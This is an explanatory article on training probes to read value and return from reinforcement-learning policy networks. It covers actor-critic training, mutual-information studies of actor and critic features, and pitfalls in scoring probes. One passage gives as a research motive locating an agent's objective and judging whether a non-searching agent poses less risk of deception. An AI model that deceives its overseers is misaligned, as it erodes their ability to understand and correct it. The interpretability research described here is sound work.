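# Probing reinforcement-learning policy networks for value and return

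## What are value and return, and what does it mean to read them from a policy network?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings and picks an action, and the environment returns a number, called the reward, that measures how well that step went. In most current systems, a neural network called the policy network picks the action. It takes in an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and outputs a probability for each available action, but no estimate of future reward.

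A policy network might still contain an estimate of value or return. Researchers look for one by training small models, called probes, on the intermediate numbers that the network's layers produce. They have probed agents that play Atari games and Pong, navigate mazes, or push boxes in Sokoban, as well as language models that choose actions. Interpreting a successful probe is harder than it looks, and much of the difficulty comes from how a few terms are defined.

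### Return, value and advantage

A policy, written π, is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, distinguishes a state, which is a complete description of the world, from an observation, which may omit information. The symbol s usually stands for both, although the agent has access only to the observation.

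The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, applied once for every step of delay:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. We discount later rewards because getting a reward sooner is better, and because the sum of rewards over an endless run may not be finite without a discount.

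A return belongs to one particular run. Value is what the return comes to on average, over the chances of the environment and the agent's own random choices. Three versions of it matter:

- State value: V(s) = the expected return from state s when the agent follows π throughout.
- Action value: Q(s, a) = the expected return from state s when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards.
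- Advantage: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state.

V(s) measures how well an agent is expected to do from state s, but it doesn't show which action is better. It can be high or low even when all the available actions are equally good. Comparing actions requires Q or the advantage.

All three quantities also depend on the policy. The returns a researcher records from an imperfect agent's games are evidence about that agent's own V, whereas the optimal value function is the expected return under the best possible play.

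### A corridor of five cells

Suppose an agent is in a corridor of five cells with a goal just past one end, so the cells are at distances 1 to 5 from the goal. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, nothing else earns a reward, and γ is 0.9. The values can be calculated one cell at a time with the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the expected reward on the next move plus γ times the expected value of the state it leads to. For an agent that always walks towards the goal, the nearest cell is worth 1, the next 0.9, the one after that 0.9 × 0.9, and so on. The last row of the table gives the values for a hesitant agent, which at each step either moves towards the goal or stands still, with equal probability.

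| Distance from the goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the agent always walks to the goal | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Value if the agent stands still half the time | 0.909 | 0.744 | 0.609 | 0.498 | 0.407 |

At distance 3, the hesitant agent's V is 0.609. If it steps forward, it reaches a cell where V is 0.744, so Q for stepping is 0.9 × 0.744, or about 0.669. Q for standing still is 0.9 × 0.609, or about 0.548. The advantages are therefore +0.061 for stepping and −0.061 for standing still.

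Probing studies look for state value, closeness to reward, and the location of the goal, which are easy to confuse in this corridor. For the agent that walks straight to the goal, value is 0.9 raised to the power (distance − 1), so distance determines value. The relation is slightly curved, but a straight line in distance accounts for 99.6 per cent of the variation in value across the five cells. On this evidence, a readout that had found only the number of steps to the goal would look like one that had found expected return.

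Value depends on more than distance to reward. The hesitant agent has lower values at the same distances. A reward of 10 at distance 5 is worth 6.56, far more than an adjacent reward of 1. In a long game, closeness to reward usually refers to the next reward, whereas V also includes all the later ones.

Goal location is also different from value. Suppose the goal lies past the left end in some episodes and past the right end in others. In the middle cell, the value is 0.81 either way, but the agent should move left in one case and right in the other. The positions of the goal and the agent together determine the distance and the value, but the goal's direction can't be recovered from the value alone.

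### Actor and critic

Some agents estimate Q for every action and take the highest. Policy-gradient methods skip that step and adjust the policy network directly, so that actions which turned out better than usual become more probable. To say what "usual" is, training needs an estimate of V, and actor-critic methods train a second component to supply it. The actor is the policy network. The critic, or value head, is a network or an output layer that learns to predict expected return. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, set out how to combine the two. After each move from state s to state s′, training computes

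δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state, less what the critic had predicted for the old one. With an accurate critic, δ equals the advantage on average. Their estimator adds up the δ of the present step and of later ones, with weights that shrink at a chosen rate: a slow rate relies more on the rewards that actually came in, which are noisy, and a fast one relies more on the critic, which may be wrong.

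Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the actor-critic algorithm behind many of the agents that researchers probe. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure in which the agent plays for a fixed number of steps and the critic's predictions are used to estimate the advantage of each action taken. Several rounds of updates then raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower the probability of the rest. PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, because larger updates on the same data often ruin a policy. Meanwhile, the critic learns by reducing the squared error between its predictions and its targets for the return.

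The critic is needed only during training. When the trained agent acts, the actor turns an observation into probabilities and the agent draws an action from them, so one could delete the critic's output layer without changing the agent's behavior. In the corridor, the training signal also disappears as the agent learns. At distance 3, stepping forward has an advantage of +0.061 for the hesitant agent, so training makes that step more likely. Once the agent always steps forward, V and Q for stepping are both 0.81 there, and the advantage is zero. The agent now walks to the goal, but we can't tell from this behavior whether the actor's layers ever held the numbers that produced it.

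The actor and critic often share their lower layers, called a shared trunk, and split into separate output heads only near the end. PPO then trains both on one combined objective, so errors in predicting the return change the layers that feed the actor. If a probe finds value in a shared trunk, the critic's training may have put it there. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two representations specialise when the networks are separate. The actor's leans towards information relevant to choosing actions, and the critic's towards value and the way the environment changes. Probing an actor with its own layers is therefore a cleaner test of whether a policy carries an estimate of value.

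A critic outputs its value estimate, so there is little to search for. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) studied a PPO critic in the survival game Crafter by changing one detail of a state and recording how the predicted value changed. An actor has no such output, so researchers use probes to look for a value estimate inside it.

### What a probe is

A probe is a function that researchers fit to a network's activations to predict a quantity they choose. The network is frozen, meaning that it does not change while they train the probe. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in their work on image classifiers, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine to measure it without affecting it.

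The simplest kind is linear. Let h be the list of activations at one layer. The probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

prediction = w·h + b

Researchers fit the probe by finding the w and b that bring its predictions closest to the known targets. A nonlinear probe replaces the linear probe's weighted sum with a small multilayer network, which can pick up more complicated relations but can also compute more of the quantity itself instead of reading it from the activations. To build the data, researchers let the agent act, record the activations at every step, and pair each record with the quantity they want to predict. For value, that might be the return that followed each step or the critic's prediction. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) collects data this way for a robot policy, layer by layer, and fits a linear probe to a training portion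 of the recorded runs.

Three scores recur, and each suits a different kind of target:

- R-squared, for numbers such as value, is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average.
- F1, for yes-or-no labels such as "a reward arrives within ten steps", is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's yeses that are right) and recall (the share of true yeses that it catches).
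- Held-out accuracy, for categories such as which end the goal is at, is the share of correct answers on examples that the probe did not see while it was learning.

These numbers mean little without a baseline. If a reward is near in only 5 per cent of frames, a probe that always answers "no" is 95 per cent accurate but never detects a nearby reward. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) therefore subtracts the accuracy of always giving the most common answer from the probe's accuracy, then divides the result by the gap between that baseline and 100 per cent. In this example, a probe with 97 per cent accuracy would score (97 − 95) / (100 − 95) = 0.4.

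### Three claims that a good score can tempt one to make

If a probe predicts value well from an actor's activations, one might claim that value can be computed from the activations, that the network computes it, or that the network uses it to choose actions. Each claim requires more evidence than the one before.

A good held-out score directly shows only that value is decodable, meaning that it can be computed from the activations. For example, if one layer of the corridor agent has five units, each of which switches on in exactly one cell, a linear probe with the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656 predicts the value perfectly, with an R-squared of 1. But the layer encodes only which cell the agent is in. The values are in the probe's weights, which the researcher's training produced. If the goal moves to the other end, the probe will still output the old values.

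A network's activations can be useful to a probe even if the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits and found that its random layers cut the probe's error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. Activations are a function of the input, so anything a probe can work out from them could in principle be worked out from the pixels.

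Claiming that the network itself computes value requires evidence, for example that value is easier to read from the trained layers than from the raw observation or an untrained copy, and that the same readout keeps tracking expected return when the goal moves. Even then, the actor may not use that value. This is clearest when the actor and critic share a trunk, because the critic's head needs value information there whether or not the actor's head uses it.

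The claim that the network acts on value is a causal one. A successful probe shows that a layer contains certain information, but not whether the network's output depends on it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method in language processing, attributes this problem to researchers training the network and the probe separately, for different tasks. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), changing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's readout but not the model's behaviour. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports that a linear probe can read the value of candidate actions from language-model agents, but that this value does not determine what the agents do.

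A network causally uses information if altering that information inside the network changes the action in the way its content predicts. For example, two corridor agents at distance 3 from the goal can behave identically but choose their actions differently. One compares the values of the neighbouring cells, 0.9 ahead and 0.729 behind, and moves to the higher. If a researcher overwrites the 0.729 with 0.95, that agent should turn round. The other has learned only to walk towards the goal, so the same edit to any value its layers hold should not change its action.

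### Why researchers look for value in an actor

That difference between two outwardly identical agents explains much of the interest in probing for value. An agent that compares expected outcomes might find new ways to pursue them when its circumstances change, and its value estimates would be a clue to its goals. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues describe their exploratory project on Pong-playing agents as part of a research programme on whether networks choose actions by search, meaning that they examine possible courses of action, and what objective guides the search. If researchers could locate the objective, they might be able to redirect the search to a new goal while keeping the agent's abilities. If they could show that an agent does not search, that might suggest that it generalises less well and perhaps poses a lower risk of deception.

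Dumas and colleagues see finding the agent's estimate of value as a natural first step. They also think a policy network probably needs some internal representation of value to choose its actions. This is a conjecture, and the agent that has only learned to walk towards the goal is a reason to doubt it.

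## Does a policy need to represent its expected return?

A policy may seem to need a representation of its expected return, because reliably picking the best action seems to require comparing estimates of how well each action will turn out. Someone who picks a good chess move, for example, has usually imagined a few moves and compared where they lead.

The way actors learn makes the guess more plausible. PPO makes actions with positive advantage more probable, so over millions of updates an actor's weights come to reflect which actions led to higher returns. An actor also can't memorise the right action for every screen of a large game, because most screens will be new to it. It needs a general rule, and choosing the action that leads to the higher value would work on any screen.

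But training only requires the actor to rank the actions correctly. Adding 100 to every action value wouldn't change the ranking. An actor can also map situations directly to actions, like the corridor agent that had learned only to walk towards the goal. If the goal is always past the left end, stepping left is the best action in every cell, so the actor's layers could discard the agent's position, which they would need to calculate value.

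### When the best action is simpler than its value

The same thing happens in less artificial settings. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from Ninja, one of the 16 procedurally generated video games in the Procgen benchmark. Two levels open with scenes that differ only in their background patterns and colours, and in both the agent should move right. A PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. The only reward is 10 points at the end, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the opening scenes are worth about 9.76 and 9.51. The actor doesn't need this difference to choose its action, but a critic can predict it only by recognising the level, for example by learning that a black background goes with a short level.

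They also trained an actor to avoid representing how much of the episode remains. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell from the actor's features which of two moments in an episode came first, while the actor was trained to produce features that prevented this. In a game like Ninja, the number of remaining steps largely determines the value, so this training also works against representing value. On a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100, the agent scored 163.7 on unseen levels, compared to 162.3 for the same agent without the discriminator, a difference well within the margin of error. The training may not have removed all the information about remaining steps, and some games give rewards before the end, but the actor evidently performed about as well without the information it lost.

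*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that an optimal policy can be much easier to represent than the optimal value function. It constructs decision problems in which a network with a fixed number of layers can represent the optimal policy, but computing the optimal value function is P-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists think that networks of fixed depth can't solve such problems once they get large, so an actor could play perfectly without being able to compute V. But in other problems that the paper constructs, the optimal policy and the optimal value function are both NP-complete, so choosing the best action is about as hard as working out its value.

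Some training methods rely on the actor needing less information than the critic. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), one actor learns in several environments at once, and the same state can have different values in different environments. Only the critic receives an index that identifies the environment. The deployed agent uses neither the critic nor the index.

These examples show that a policy need not represent its expected return. Whether trained policies do so anyway is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the network.

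### Why a shared trunk settles little

In agents that learn from images, the value head on a shared trunk is often a single linear layer, an arrangement that Moon, Lee and Song (2022) describe in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. This head has the same form as a linear probe on the last shared layer, so value is decodable from that layer by construction. A probe trained to predict the critic's output can reach an R-squared of 1 by learning the value head's weights, and a probe trained to predict the return can do as well as the critic.

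The actor might not use any of the value information in the layers it shares with the critic. For example, the last shared layer could have two units, one that holds the value of the state and another that is +1 when the agent should go left and −1 when it should go right. The critic's head uses only the value unit, and the actor's head uses only the direction unit. A probe would recover value perfectly, but setting the value unit to zero would never change an action.

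Training the critic also shapes the earlier layers it shares with the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that if the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. So a probe's success on the shared layers depends partly on how much weight the developer gave the critic's loss.

An actor with separate layers that the value loss never trains is more informative. Researchers once doubted that such actors could learn well from images. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) compared shared and separate networks for PPO on Procgen and concluded that sharing was critical. Raileanu and Fergus suggest this is because the actor's training signal is sparse and noisy, while value-prediction errors provide a denser and steadier one.

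An actor can still learn these games without any training on value. Raileanu and Fergus had their actor predict the advantage instead, and it learned well and did better on new levels than a version that predicted value. Garcin and colleagues trained separate PPO actor and critic networks with no extra prediction task, and these outperformed the shared version on both training levels and unseen ones. Training settings may explain why they succeeded where Cobbe and colleagues had not. Garcin and colleagues' separate critic made nine passes over each batch of data and their separate actor made one, whereas the shared network made three.

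### What an actor needs and what a critic needs

Garcin and colleagues began with a theoretical account of why the two networks might want different features. They treat each network as a representation φ, which turns an observation into features, followed by a head ω, which turns the features into an output. For a training loss ℓ, they call a representation φ* optimal if it meets two conditions:

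1. The lowest loss that any head can reach using φ* equals the lowest loss that any head and any representation can reach together: min over ω of ℓ(ω, φ*) = min over ω and φ of ℓ(ω, φ).
2. No other representation that meets this condition has fewer distinct internal states.

In other words, an optimal representation keeps everything its head needs and otherwise compresses as much as possible.

Their example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. Each level has its own specifications for a good part and its own number and order of parts. The agent sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part it is currently inspecting. It accepts or rejects that part, earns a higher reward for a correct decision than for an incorrect one, and moves on to the next. The episode ends when the parts run out or the agent accepts a defective part.

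An optimal actor needs only two internal states here, one for "accept" and one for "reject". Once it has used the details of the shapes and specifications to decide, it can discard them.

The critic needs one internal state for each distinct value. If a correct decision earns 1 and γ is 0.9, an agent that makes no mistakes has a value of 1 with one part left, 1.9 with two left and 2.71 with three left. A level with ten parts has ten different values, so the critic needs ten states.

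Neither representation can replace the other. If defects are equally likely at every position, knowing that the agent is about to reject a part doesn't help predict how many parts remain, so a probe on the actor's two states would do no better than guessing the average value. Conversely, with three parts left, a good part and a defective part have the same value, so the critic's states don't show which action is right. An agent with only the critic's states would do best to reject every part, since that avoids ending the episode early.

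The example proves that a perfect actor can lack any information about value, but not that trained actors do. Ordinary training doesn't require a network to discard what it doesn't need, and a layer with hundreds of units has room for far more than two states. Garcin and colleagues also argue that a shared representation generally can't be optimal for both the actor and the critic. This argument depends heavily on the second condition, since a wide enough trunk could hold both sets of features without being the smallest representation for either. In their experiments, however, a separated PPO agent outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters, which is some evidence that size isn't the whole problem.

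### What Garcin and colleagues measured

To see what trained networks keep, Garcin and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H, the entropy, measures how uncertain a quantity is. If X and Y are independent, their joint entropy is the sum of the two separate entropies and the mutual information is zero. On the assembly line, the actor's two states would have zero mutual information with the number of parts left, and the critic's states would have as much as possible. Mutual information includes relationships of any shape, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between a linear probe and a nonlinear one.

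They trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game with PPO and two related algorithms, phasic policy gradient (PPG) and delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), using both shared and separate representations. At the end of training, they sampled 4,096 time steps of each agent's play and estimated four kinds of information in the agent's features. The table compares the actor and critic of separated PPO with the shared representation of ordinary PPO.

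| Information in the features about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took, given the features before and after it | +23% | −48% |
| Which features come at the next step | −96% | +324% |

The amount of information a network has about the level measures how far it could rely on recognising particular levels. The paper proves that the gap between an agent's average return on its training levels and its average return on all levels is at most √(2D² × I / N), where I is the actor's information about the level, N is the number of training levels and D is a constant at least twice the size of any value. If the actor's features did not depend on the level, I would be zero and there would be no gap.

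For the return, they used the discounted rewards that the agent collected from each step to the end of the episode, not the critic's prediction. The action measure is high when the features record changes caused by the agent's own actions. The last measure is high when pairs of features from consecutive steps can be told apart from random pairs. A critic benefits from this kind of information because a state's value depends on the values of the states that follow. If defects occur at random, the inspector's two states contain none of this information, since rejecting one part doesn't help predict the next.

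Three of the four rows are what we would expect from the assembly line. The actor retains less information about the level and almost none about what comes next, but more about actions, and the critic shows the opposite pattern. The row for the return is the exception. The separate actor was never trained on a value loss, but it held 37 per cent more information about the return than a shared trunk trained directly on one.

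### Why the actor's value information rose

The simplest reading is that the actor had learned to extract value from the screen. Garcin and colleagues considered whether information about value might pass from the critic into the actor's weights through the advantages, which are computed from the critic's predictions and used to train the actor. The alternative is that the critic influences which situations the agent ends up in, and the screens in those situations contain more information about the return. The actor's features could then hold more value information even if the network were no better at extracting it.

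The corridor shows how behaviour can make this difference. The hesitant agent's return from a given cell varies from run to run with how often it happens to stand still, while the return of the agent that walks straight to the goal depends only on the cell. A picture of the corridor therefore contains more information about the return when the second agent is playing, even if both agents process the picture in the same way.

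To separate these explanations, Garcin and colleagues divided the value information in the features by the value information in the observations that produced them. The result is the fraction of the available information that the network extracts:

C = I(features; return) / I(observations; return), capped at 1

Their appendix gives this fraction as 89.3 per cent (standard error 2 points) for shared PPO, 90.1 per cent (standard error 4 points) for the separate actor, and 93.7 per cent for the separate critic. The actor's fraction therefore hardly changed, and the difference is not statistically significant, but the amount of value information in the observations rose. The fraction of level information that the actor extracted fell significantly, from 65.2 to 52.3 per cent, so the method can detect a large change in extraction.

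Garcin and colleagues conclude that leakage into the actor's weights probably didn't happen in PPO. The standard errors allow for a change of several points in either direction, so a small amount of leakage remains possible. It is less certain that the critic's influence accounts for the whole rise in value information in the observations. The separated agents played better than the shared ones, and if they also behaved more consistently, their returns would have been easier to predict for that reason alone. But better play can't be the full explanation. When the critic alone was given an extra training task called MICo, which shapes features to reflect differences in value, the observations that the agent collected held more value information in most cases, although its performance generally got worse.

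The figure of about 90 per cent means that an actor with no training on value kept most of the information about the return that was available in its input. A researcher who probes such an actor may well find value, but the actor could have passed it along as part of a detailed description of the screen, without computing an estimate. The appendix tables do not include results for an untrained network, which would help show how much of the 90 per cent came from learning.

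### Training value into the actor on purpose

An actor can be trained to predict value even when the actor and critic are separate networks. In the PPG algorithm of Cobbe and colleagues, the policy network has a second output head that predicts value. This head is there only to improve the features that the policy uses, and isn't used to choose actions or calculate advantages.

Training alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the actor and critic train separately as in PPO, and the algorithm stores the states they encounter along with the targets for the return. After 32 rounds of this, an auxiliary phase trains the policy network on all the stored data to reduce

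½·(V_aux(s) − V_target)² + β·KL(π_old, π)

averaged over the stored states. The squared error trains the extra head, and the layers beneath it, to predict the return. The other term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones, so penalising it keeps the agent's behaviour nearly the same while its features change. The procedure is known as value distillation, since it transfers what the critic has learned into the actor. The algorithm in *DNA* (2022) does something similar, by training the policy network to reproduce the value network's outputs while limiting changes to the policy.

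In a PPG actor, the extra value head and the policy share every layer except their final linear ones. Value is therefore linearly decodable from the last shared layer, as it is from a shared trunk, because that layer was trained to predict value. Interpreting a probe on any actor requires knowing whether its layers ever received such training.

Distillation often helps the agent. Cobbe and colleagues found that PPG needed less experience than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. But other evidence suggests that learning value can hurt. Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents, each with one network shared between policy and value, on 200 to 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones but predicted value less accurately.

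Garcin and colleagues explain the conflict by splitting an actor's value information into two parts:

I(features; return) = I(features; return | level) + level-specific information

The first term is the information the features carry about the return once the level is known. On the assembly line, this would include how many parts are left to inspect. The level-specific term comes from recognising the level, as when a network associates a black background with an early finish. Features of the first kind may be useful in a new level, but level-specific features encourage the actor to memorise.

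The size and variety of the batches affect which kind of feature the network learns. On a small batch, it can fit many of the returns by memorising the levels it has just seen. PPG's auxiliary phase uses a batch 32 times larger, drawn from many rounds of play, so features that predict the return across levels are more useful. *PPG Reloaded* (2023), a study of all 16 Procgen games, found that PPG worked because of varied data and the limit on policy change. It also found that distilling rarely and reusing the critic's data many times, which researchers had previously credited, were not essential.

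Garcin and colleagues repeated the batch-size experiment and tracked the information in the actor's features. Information about the level rose mainly because of the extra distillation updates. The agent's performance and its information about value increased only when distillation used large, varied batches.

Even then, the actor may benefit from something other than value. Another extra task trains the network to judge whether one observation really follows from another after a given action. Adding this task to the actor tended to improve PPG and DCPG but generally reduced the actor's value information. Adding MICo to the actor usually raised value information and lowered performance. Garcin and colleagues suggest that an actor gains from learning things that hold across levels, and that it matters less whether those things concern value.

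DCPG can also introduce value information into an actor. In Moon and colleagues' design, the actor and critic share one network. The value predictions stay nearly fixed while the policy trains, and are then trained on a larger store of data. This makes the critic less likely to memorise recent states, but it also trains the shared layers directly on value.

### How far to trust the estimates

Mutual information is hard to estimate from samples. Garcin and colleagues estimated it from the distance between each sample and its third-nearest neighbour. A Procgen screen has 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, and they had only 4,096 samples for each estimate. They report that the method sometimes underestimates the information in observations with this many dimensions. The calculated fraction can then exceed 100 per cent, which is impossible, so the fraction is capped. Figures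 near 90 per cent may also be too high. The explanation for the actor's 37 per cent rise relies on these same estimates of the information in the observations. Changing the number of neighbours and the distance measure made little difference to the results, but this check wouldn't reveal an error shared by all the versions.

Even a perfect estimate of the information would not show what form it takes. A layer that scrambled the pixels reversibly would preserve all the information about the return and score 100 per cent, even if no simple probe could read value from it. The scores for PPG and PPO show the same limitation. PPG's separate actor extracts 94.1 per cent of the available value information, not far above the PPO actor's 90.1 per cent, but only the PPG actor was trained in a way that makes value readable with a single weighted sum.

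## How is a value probe trained, and what can make its score misleading?

To train a value probe on an actor, a researcher has to choose which states to record, what to use as the label, how flexible to make the probe, and what to compare its score with. Each choice can change the score even when the network stays the same.

### Fitting the probe

Researchers record a layer's activations over many episodes, label every time step, and then divide the episodes into training, validation and test sets. They fit the probe to the training set, use the validation set to choose its settings, and score its predictions on the test set.

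*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained its probes on 3,000 episodes of a Sokoban agent's play and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. It also probed earlier checkpoints of the agent, collecting new data for each one because the probe labels depended on how the agent behaved. A value probe also needs new data for each checkpoint, because value depends on the agent's behavior.

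For a numerical label, a common linear probe is ridge regression. It chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (y − w·h − b)² + λ·‖w‖²

where h is the list of activations at one time step, y is the label, and the sum runs over the training set. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. Let H be a table with one row per time step and one column per activation, and let y now be the whole list of labels. After subtracting the average from each column of H and from y, the best weights are

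w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy

where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. The constant b then makes the average prediction equal the average label.

The corridor agent that always walks to the goal has a layer with one unit for each cell, so a probe without a penalty fits its values exactly. With λ = 1 and ten time steps from each cell in the training set, every prediction moves one-eleventh of the way towards the average value, 0.819, so the cell next to the goal gets 0.984 instead of 1.

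The penalty matters more when a layer has at least as many activations as there are time steps. Without it, the probe could fit the training labels exactly even if they were random. Alain and Bengio faced this problem with an image classifier whose early layers had a few million features. They suggest keeping a fixed random subset of the features or averaging each feature map over the image. For a game-playing agent, averaging discards the positions of objects, and value may depend on them.

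A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of its own, and no exact formula gives its best weights. Researchers therefore train it by gradient descent, and the result can depend on the starting weights and on when they stop training.

### What each label tests

The possible labels can differ even in the corridor. The table lists them at distance 5 for the hesitant agent, which stands still half the time.

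| Label | At distance 5 | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's output | 0.407, if the critic is accurate | The activations predict the critic's estimates, including its errors |
| Observed return | 0.656 in a run without pauses, less with every pause | The activations predict what the agent goes on to earn |
| Value from a solver | 0.656 | The activations predict the result of perfect play |
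| Distance to the goal | 5 | The activations predict how far away the goal is |

Observed returns are right on average but noisy. If each cell supplied the same number of time steps, even a probe that gave the hesitant agent's exact V in every cell would have an R-squared of only about 0.66 against the observed returns. Random pauses account for the remaining third of the variation, so a score of 0.6 would be close to the best possible. Using the critic's output as the target tends to produce higher scores because it is less noisy, but a probe can then score well by reproducing the critic's mistakes.

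A solver removes the noise when the environment is simple enough. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, the agent steers a hidden machine with a handful of states. At each step a symbol moves the machine to a new state. The agent picks the symbol with probability p, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. The best achievable value follows by working backwards from the end:

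V(q, 0) = 1 if q is an accepting state, and 0 otherwise

V(q, r) = p · max over a of V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − p) · average over a of V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

Here q is the machine's state, r is the number of steps left, and δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a. This is the value of perfect play. An imperfect agent's own V would use an average weighted by that agent's action probabilities instead of the maximum. In Sokoban, a search algorithm can find the shortest solution to a level, but *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that this takes between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor.

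A label that is easier to obtain is whether a reward occurs in the current frame. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, liken this to value with a very small discount factor. Across nine Atari games, they found that visual features that scored higher on this test also tended to produce better agents. It is still a weak test for value. In the corridor with γ at 0, the five values are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so a probe only has to identify the cell beside the goal.

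### Neighbouring frames and slow trends

Consecutive frames of a game look almost the same and are followed by almost the same return. If a researcher shuffles all the frames before splitting them into training and test sets, most test frames will have a near-copy in the training set, and a flexible probe can score well by matching each test frame to its near-copy. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah et al., 2019) used training and test sets with no frames in common, but removing exact duplicates doesn't remove near-copies.

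*When Does Reward Teach State?* instead puts 70 per cent of episodes in the training set and the rest in the test set, so no episode contributes to both. The score may still be misleading if the same levels recur across episodes, because the probe could learn to associate each level with its typical return. Testing on new levels, as in the Sokoban study, prevents this.

A related problem arose in neuroscience, where many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent the values of actions. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that even weak correlations over time can make neurons appear to represent action values when they don't. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* explains that neural activity and action value both tend to drift slowly, so they can rise and fall together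 by chance. One check is to compare a neuron's activity with action values from a different session.

A value probe can score well by relying on a trend that all the episodes share, such as return rising as the goal gets closer. To check for this, a researcher can pair the activations from each episode with the returns from another episode, step by step, and fit the probe again. If the refitted probe still scores well, the original score may reflect a shared trend.

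### When position or time stands in for value

In the original corridor, a probe given only distance predicts value with an R-squared of 0.996. If every episode starts in the farthest cell, a probe on a layer that encodes only the number of steps taken would score just as well.

Even outside toy examples, a value probe can score well by tracking a simpler quantity that correlates with value. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* fitted a probe to its critic's output and suggests that the probe may count the squares the agent still has to walk. In Atari's Boxing, the screen shows the time left in the round, which limits how many more points the agent can score. Anand and colleagues trained linear probes on the features produced by one training method, and these recovered the clock with an F1 of 0.79 but the player's vertical position with an F1 of 0.04. A value probe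 on such features might predict the return reasonably well from the clock alone.

To separate value from position, researchers need episodes in which one changes without the other. Detours partly separate them. Suppose a wall blocks the direct path, so that a cell three squares from the goal is now seven steps away. Its value falls from 0.81 to 0.531, although its straight-line distance is the same. But the length of the shortest path still determines the value, so a probe that decodes only path length would still predict value accurately.

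Varying the goal's reward separates value from both kinds of distance. Suppose the goal is worth 1 in half the episodes and 2 in the rest, and its colour shows which reward applies. The middle cell is then worth 0.81 or 1.62. If all the cells come up equally often, no readout based on distance alone can have an R-squared above 0.16.

However, a linear probe trained on both kinds of episode could combine distance with the goal's colour and score 0.98 without any unit that represents value. A more revealing test is to train the probe only on episodes with a reward of 1, freeze it, and then test it on episodes with a reward of 2. A distance readout would still predict 0.81 in the middle cell, half the true value. Its R-squared would be about −10.6, which is negative because its predictions are worse than always guessing the average. The predictions of a value readout should rise with the reward.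 The actor doesn't need to represent the size of the reward here, because it should walk to the goal either way, so passing this test would be strong evidence that its layers represent more than the right action.

Changing the discount factor helps test whether a readout follows value or just distance. An agent trained with γ = 0.5 would walk to the goal in the same way, but the cells would be worth 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. A straight line in distance fits these values with an R-squared of only 0.87. If a network computes its own value, a simple probe should fit the returns best when the researcher calculates them with the discount factor used in training. This test requires a restricted probe, because a probe reading a layer with a separate unit for each cell would fit the values for any discount factor.

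Researchers can also control for position and time statistically. They first predict value from position and step number, then add the activations and measure how much the held-out score improves. The first model should be flexible, for example by making a separate prediction for each cell. A straight line would miss the slight curve in the values, and the activations would then improve the score by fitting that curve. In the original corridor, position already determines value, so the improvement would be zero even for an agent that did compute value. This control is useful only where value varies between states with the same position and step number.

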